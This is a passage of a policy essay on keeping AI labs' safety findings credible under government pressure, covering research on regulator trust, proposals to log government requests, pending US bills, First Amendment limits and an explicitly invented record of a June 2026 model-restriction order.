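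A good government test roughly makes up for the labs' reduced effort, but a political hold does not. If labs mistake a political hold for a real test, the public ends up with more unsafe models than if the government had done nothing.

### Research on independence and trust

The calculation shows what outsiders should believe, but people may not reason this way. Scholars of regulation have long argued that an agency's independence makes its policies credible, though the evidence is mixed.

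LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports that the independence of national competition authorities had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation, which greater credibility might have affected. This may be because the study measured formal independence, which Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) point out in *The independence of regulatory authorities* is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. This is a reason for caution about labs' organisation charts, including OpenAI's separation of its advisory group from its chief executive.

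Studies of the European Food Safety Authority, which gives scientific advice to the European Union, tested the idea more directly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2025), in *Independent agencies, credible policies?*, found some sign that stakeholders who saw the agency as more independent also considered its science more credible, but their experiments did not consistently confirm that independence was the cause. Stakeholders' existing positions on an issue strongly influenced whether they believed the agency.

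Mazepus and Rimkutė (2026), in *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy*, examined how resisting pressure affects an agency's perceived legitimacy. They gave 1,519 people in Finland and Slovakia a story in which the national parliament pressed an agency to change its advice on storing aged meat, and the agency either gave in or refused. Participants then rated the agency's legitimacy from 1 to 7, based on questions such as whether they trusted it and would support following its advice.

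People who read nothing about political pressure rated the authority's legitimacy at 4.64 on average. Those who read that it had resisted pressure rated it at 4.20, and those who read that it had given in gave a rating that was not significantly different. Participants rated the authority as less independent when it gave in, so they had noticed what it did, but they did not see it as less legitimate.

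These results conflict with the calculation, in which an agency that resists pressure should be as believable as one that faced none. Perhaps participants took the parliament's objection as a sign that the advice was wrong. Mazepus and Rimkutė suggest that some people may see resistance to elected politicians as undemocratic. The comparison with people who read nothing about pressure was not part of the original plan, and fewer than a third of participants said they knew the authority well.

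Legitimacy in this experiment also differs from credibility. The authority's legitimacy scores rose slightly when its message expressed care for consumers, even though the message contained no new information about the meat. A lab could likewise win public trust with a reassuring tone without giving outsiders better evidence about its models.

### Evidence from the vaccine approvals

Research on the Covid-19 vaccines fits the calculation better. Opinion polls in 2020 could not separate the effect of political pressure from everything else that was happening, but experiments could. The University of Washington's *Timing of COVID-19 Vaccine Approval and Endorsement by Public Figures* (2021) summarises two experiments by Bokemper and colleagues. Suspicious timing alone made a vaccine's approval less convincing, as people's stated intention to get vaccinated was 14% lower when the approval was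 announced a week before the presidential election instead of a week after it.

It also matters who endorses a product. In an experiment from October 2020, *Endorsements vs. information* found that an endorsement by President Trump lowered intentions to vaccinate by about 9 percentage points, while one by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, raised them by 5.5 points. When people saw both, Fauci's endorsement cancelled out the negative effect of Trump's.

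People also responded to the standard regulators used. *How Does the Vaccine Approval Procedure Affect Covid-19 Vaccination Intentions?* (Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues, 2022) found that a more thorough approval procedure raised intentions to get vaccinated by 13 percentage points compared with emergency authorisation.

*Does policy uncertainty boost vaccine hesitancy?* (Carpenter, 2024) found that hesitancy rose sharply between late August and early October 2020, mainly among people who had trusted the government and vaccines most. It identified events at the FDA and in the election campaign as plausible triggers. The calculation would predict this pattern, because someone who relies on an approval loses more when it becomes less reliable than someone who never believed it. Confidence later recovered among Asian Americans but not among Black Americans, so removing the pressure does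 not necessarily restore trust.

Many of the outsiders who matter most to AI labs are officials, business customers and other professionals. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?* tested people in similar positions, including politicians, civil servants and business representatives. Their trust in a regulator depended more on its performance than on whether it was national or European. Such people may judge a lab by its record, but its record on catastrophic risk is hard to interpret. If no catastrophe follows a release, the lab may have judged the model correctly or been lucky.

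### Where the analogies fail

Unlike the public agencies in most of the older cases, a lab judges its own products. In the vaccine case, its position is closer to Pfizer's than to the FDA's.

Congress also sets the FDA's standards, and a court can strike down an FDA decision that breaks them, whereas a lab writes its own standard and can change it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that labs have no forum where they must justify their safety decisions. This is slightly overstated, because California can penalise a lab for ignoring its published policy. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that even following OpenAI's framework fully would not ensure any particular safeguard. The calculation assumes that frameworks always catch 80% of unsafe models, but a lab can lower that share by revising its framework.

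AI models also change much faster than drugs or aircraft. Plan B remained essentially the same drug throughout a ten-year dispute, so each new study and ruling added to what outsiders knew about it. A lab can change a model's safeguards within weeks, and OpenAI replaced the abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra with a new version in seven weeks. By the time an investigator establishes whether a hold was justified, the public may be using a different model. Outsiders can still learn from the investigation how far to trust the lab and the officials involved, but they may learn little about the model now on sale.

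The most important difference is that a lab profits from releasing its models, whereas an FDA reviewer earns nothing extra by approving a drug. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing gives labs a strong incentive to comply only superficially with their own policies. But delay is not always bad for business. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its training delay. Vaccine makers also stood to profit from early approval, yet they promised to wait for better evidence.

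A lab's commercial interests affect what outsiders hear about government interference. A hold costs the lab money, which gives the lab a reason to complain publicly, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in June 2026. Pressure to release may suit the lab, and admitting that it gave in would embarrass both the lab and the government. The public learned of the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic largely because Anthropic refused them. Outsiders will probably hear about most holds but only some of the pressure to release, so a lab's silence is weak evidence that nobody pressed it to release a model.

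## Measures that keep a framework credible under pressure

Outsiders hear about only some of the pressure that governments put on labs, so a lab that wants people to believe its findings has to let them check who decided what. It doesn't need anyone's permission to file its findings with an outside party before the government rules, log government requests separately from its own decisions, give notice before it changes a threshold, or let evaluators publish their disagreements. Congress could also pass a law that requires officials to give written reasons, meet deadlines, treat similar models alike and answer to a court.

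### Lodging the finding first

Before a lab gives officials access to a new model, its safety staff can record their conclusions, the test results behind them and the results that would have changed their minds. The lab can then send this record to someone outside both the company and the federal government, such as an evaluator or a state office, so that it cannot quietly rewrite its earlier view if officials later demand a delay or a release. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of some internal risk assessments.

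The lab can also prove the date to the public while keeping the text secret. It adds a long random number to the document, runs both through a hash function, and publishes the result, a short string of characters. When it releases the document and the random number months later, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match. With SHA-256, a common hash function, a lab would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to produce two different findings with the same string, far more than any computer could make. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the finding by hashing a standard form containing the word "High", then one containing "Critical", and seeing which matched. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the cryptography in which they found weaknesses, so a lab should also leave a full copy with a person in case the hash function is affected.

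A dishonest lab could file two opposite findings and later reveal only the convenient one. To prevent this, the recipient has to accept only one finding for each version of a model and publish how many findings it holds.

A dated finding would have helped in the Plan B dispute, where investigators needed interviews and sworn testimony to work out when the FDA had decided to refuse the drug. The FDA's two-month rule for vaccines was easier to defend because the companies knew about it before they had any trial results.

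The measure fails if the pressure comes early enough. OpenAI was discussing the release of GPT-5.6 with the administration at least two weeks before launch, so those talks could already have influenced a finding lodged on launch day. The measure also fails if the finding is vague, because a statement such as "the safeguards are sufficient" is compatible with almost any test result.

### Logging government requests separately

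For each model, the lab would log any delay it made under its own framework, any request from an official to slow down or speed up, and how it responded to that request. In the earlier worked example, random government holds cut the chance that a delayed model is unsafe from 80% to 39%. With the log, outsiders could tell which models the lab had delayed under its own framework and still use the 80% figure for those.

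Telecoms and internet companies already publish something similar about secret surveillance demands. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand customer records without a judge's approval, and the company is usually barred from disclosing the letter. A secret court issues other orders. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, Google, Microsoft and other companies sued for the right to publish how many demands they received. The government settled in January 2014, and Congress wrote a version of the settlement into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Companies can choose among four reporting formats, none of which allows exact numbers.

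| Width of band | Lowest band | How often | What the company may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0–999 | Every six months | Letters and court orders separately, in the most detail |
| 500 | 0–499 | Every six months | Letters and court orders separately, in less detail |
| 250 | 0–249 | Every six months | One total for all demands and one for accounts targeted |
| 100 | 0–99 | Once a year, at least a year late | The same two totals |

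Twitter sued to publish exact figures and lost in a federal appeals court in 2023.

These reports are a good example of how to separate the government's actions from the company's, but AI labs should not copy their use of bands instead of exact counts. A company that received one demand and a company that received 99 can both report "0–99". Bands are still informative when a telecoms company receives thousands of demands, but a lab releases only a few models a year and might face two or three holds. A lab's log should therefore have an entry for each model. If officials can show that publishing an entry would be dangerous, the lab could publish it later.

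Some internet companies tried to get around the secrecy with a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they had received no secret demand, which they would drop if one arrived. Reddit's statement disappeared from its report for 2015, and readers inferred that it had received such a demand. A lab could do the same, but a canary works only once, and removing it doesn't reveal what the government wanted.

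AI labs have so far had more freedom than this to disclose the government's role. Anthropic and OpenAI both named the government on the day they restricted their models in June 2026. These disclosures are the best evidence that a log is practical, though both were about holding models back. A log would be most valuable for recording pressure to release a model, which a lab has more reason to leave out.

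### Notice before a threshold changes

A lab could promise to publish any looser threshold 60 days before it takes effect and to apply stricter ones immediately. During a dispute with a government, it would also have to explain what new evidence justified the change and when it obtained that evidence.

The clearest case for this rule is Anthropic's decision to narrow its pause commitment on the day its chief executive met Pete Hegseth. An organisation can still change its position during a dispute and remain believable, as Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, did when it reversed its advice on Huawei and published its reasoning step by step.

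A complete freeze on rule changes during disputes would be unworkable, because a government could stop a lab from correcting a bad rule by prolonging the dispute. The notice period also gives officials time to lobby for a different text.

A lab can evade the rule more easily by keeping the threshold and changing the test, for example by raising the score that counts as High. The promise therefore has to cover tests and safeguard standards too. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress, might give such a promise legal force. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists "modification criteria" among the subjects on which the Commerce Department would write rules. If those criteria cover changes to a lab's framework, Commerce could require labs to give notice of them.

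### Evaluators who can disagree in public

An evaluator's contract should let the lab remove dangerous details from a report but not change its conclusions. The evaluator should mark each removal and state whether the missing material would make a reader more or less worried. METR did roughly this in its review of Anthropic's Risk Report, telling readers that the withheld examples made the company's monitoring look weaker. The Pentagon's weapons testers have stronger protection because Congress must receive the same report as the defense secretary.

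Reviewers' access matters as much as their permission to publish. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that a reviewer who sees only what the lab selects is external but not independent. Being paid by the lab can also discourage reviewers from criticizing it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers hire at least one independent evaluator. A draft bill the company gave lawmakers would let labs pay these evaluators if the payment does not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule would prevent a lab from paying for a particular result, but the lab could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. Multi-year contracts, or a regulator that assigns evaluators to labs, would help more.

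Critics of the industry think voluntary access will never be enough. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition argues that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asks for mandatory, independent audits. OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. Whoever was right, the dismissal makes the coalition's demand more persuasive.

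### What the bills before Congress would do

A law gives courts a standard for reviewing officials' decisions, though it cannot make the officials honest. Judge Korman could strike down the restrictions on Plan B because a statute limited the FDA's reasons for requiring a prescription. OpenAI had no comparable statute to cite when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious AI proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a similar law in his November essay.

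| Proposal | Who tests models | When the government could stop one | What its credibility depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed outside verifiers | When it judges a model dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | How officials define "dangerous" |
| MONITOR Act | Outside verifiers | Always, until it approves the release | What happens if officials do not answer |
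| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the labs | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous, with emergency powers almost at once | What evidence an emergency order needs |
| Amodei's proposals | Outside auditors and evaluators inside the labs | When safeguards lag behind abilities, in training as well as at release | Who decides that they lag |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The original covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold helps with equal treatment because developers could tell whether the law applied to them and see that competitors faced the same test. By contrast, the White House's unpublished framework reportedly covers "state-of-the-art" models without clearly defining the term. Computing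 power is an imperfect measure of danger, but Commerce could adjust the threshold by rule. The revised bill is weaker on written reasons because, without a binding standard, an official who blocks a model has less to measure it against when explaining the decision.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, since a lab would need approval for each release. An open licence requirement is better than a secret one, but it needs deadlines. If the regulator doesn't reply, the model stays off the market and the lab has no refusal to appeal. The FDA put Plan B's maker in that position in 2005 when its commissioner postponed a decision. A missed deadline should send the case to a judge, because automatic approval would be reckless for a model that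 might help someone build a biological weapon.

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three bills and the only one with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" and emergency powers for a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI objects that such phrases call for judgement and do not specify any evidence. The timetable makes this worse, because the commerce secretary would get the emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. The secretary could probably halt models before the standards meant to guide the decision took effect, which is close to what happened in June 2026. Congress could fix this by requiring a written finding from CAISI, Commerce's testing unit, with every emergency order.

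Amodei bases his proposals on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development overall. He suggests that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Protecting credibility also requires deadlines for officials, not just this waiting period for labs. Amodei does not object to federal control in principle, since he asked for mandatory federal testing two days before the June order, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his latest proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

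The draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers in the autumn has the most exact trigger. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

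He is probably right. Commerce would have struggled to justify the Fable order under this test, since weaker public models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do. Anthropic benefits from a rule that would have protected it. "Imminent" also poorly describes a danger that depends on what an unknown attacker does next month. But a court can check numbers like these, unlike "Mythos-like capability". A better law would let officials impose a short hold based on reasonable evidence and require something closer to Anthropic's test before extending the hold.

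### First Amendment limits on licensing

The Constitution already requires some of these protections when the government licenses speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system that made cinemas submit films to a censorship board. The Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, must go to court to stop a film instead of waiting for the cinema to sue, and must prove that the film is not protected speech. The Court also required a prompt ruling from a judge.

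Courts have not settled whether these rules apply to AI models. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel ruled that requiring export licences for encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed.

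Holding back a model because it can break into computers resembles the DVD case, so courts would probably give Congress a good deal of room to regulate. Holding one back because officials dislike its political answers would be much closer to film censorship. Officials can give the first reason when their real reason is the second, so Congress should write the *Freedman* protections into any licensing law even if the courts would not insist on them.

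Informal pressure also has legal limits. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A lab would still have to prove coercion, which is easier if it has logged who called and what they asked for.

The First Amendment could also restrict laws that force labs to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to record the date and content of a government request is legally safer because it covers facts rather than a company's opinions on a controversial subject.

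### Secrecy, retaliation and politicised regulators

Officials can fairly object that a public entry might help attackers. Attackers who read that the government stopped a model because of a jailbreak learn that a jailbreak exists. The lab can publish a severity rating without the technique and, if necessary, delay the entry for a few weeks while an evaluator keeps the full version. Disclosing that an official made a request is rarely dangerous in itself, so the lab should normally do that at once.

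Labs may stay silent about government requests for fear of retaliation. Anthropic has reason to worry, because the Pentagon complained in its memo against the company of hostility "through the press". A legal duty to log requests would help, since officials could hardly treat a routine filing as an attack. Without such a duty, labs could all start logging at the same time, as nine vaccine makers made their pledge together in 2020. Neither measure would stop a determined president from giving government contracts to other companies, and a lab that depends on those contracts may risk keeping an incomplete log.

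A regulator created by statute can also become political. Kathleen Sebelius used her legal authority to overrule the FDA on Plan B, and Hegseth cut the staff of a testing office that Congress had designed to be independent. The industry might capture the regulator instead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down, and a leading company can gain from rules that hold back its competitors.

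State laws offer some protection against both dangers, because a federal official who ignores a risk cannot stop California from acting on it. Earlier proposals would have weakened this protection. OpenAI's June blueprint would have copied several state laws into federal law and then overridden the states (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft of that bill the best federal framework yet, but thought it harmful overall because it would override state laws. The three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place. As a result, more governments will be able to stop a model,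 and some of them will have political motives too.

Finally, a lab writes its own log and could lie in it. Outsiders can partly check surveillance reports against the national totals that the director of national intelligence publishes for the same kinds of demand. If Commerce published a list of its requests to labs, outsiders could compare it with the labs' logs. SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These measures would not reveal a phone call that both sides left out of their records. Only an employee who knew about the call could report it, so whistleblowers need legal protection.

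### A public record of the June 2026 order

Here is how the record might have looked if all five measures had been in force when Commerce restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and if a law had limited emergency holds to 14 days unless a judge extended them. The main events are real, but the filings, the time limit and the evaluator's report are invented.

| Date | Filed by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
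| 8 June | Anthropic, with an outside evaluator | **Finding:** Fable 5's safeguards are strong enough for general release. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. We expect narrower ones. Our framework has no threshold for cyberattack. |
| 9 June | Anthropic | **Decision:** release Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. **Government position:** approval or no objection, with the official's name and the date. |
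| 12 June, 1pm | Anthropic | **Request:** withdraw both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat". **Our reply:** attached in full. |
| 12 June, 5:21pm | Commerce | **Order:** no foreign national may use either model without a licence. **Reason for Fable 5:** a reported bypass, with CAISI's assessment of it. **Reason for Mythos 5:** risk of diversion to the wrong users, with classified evidence for a judge. **Ends:** when Anthropic blocks the bypass and accounts for who has access, or on 26 June. |
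| 12 June, 10pm | Anthropic | **Action:** both models withdrawn worldwide. **Cause:** government hold. **Finding:** unchanged. |
| 19 June | Outside evaluator | **Review:** results of repeating the bypass on weaker public models, a severity rating, and any disagreement with Anthropic or Commerce. |
| 26 June | Commerce | **Change:** more than 100 US companies and agencies may use Mythos 5. **Fable 5:** extension requested from the court, with reasons. |
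| 30 June | Commerce and Anthropic | **Hold lifted.** **Changed at the government's request:** a new classifier that blocks the bypass in more than 99% of cases and refuses more harmless requests. **Other commitments:** listed separately. **Finding and thresholds:** unchanged. |

Several arguments that month would have been much shorter. The entry for 9 June would have shown whether officials approved the release, and the attached reply whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Commerce would have had to explain separately why it restricted Mythos 5, so the public would not have spent two weeks arguing about a jailbreak if officials were mainly worried about who had access. CAISI's assessment would have been the most valuable entry because it would have shown whether the government's own testers thought the bypass was serious before the secretary acted.

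Anthropic would also have had to concede to every reader, in its first entry four days before the order, that its safety framework had no threshold for the capability that most worried the government.
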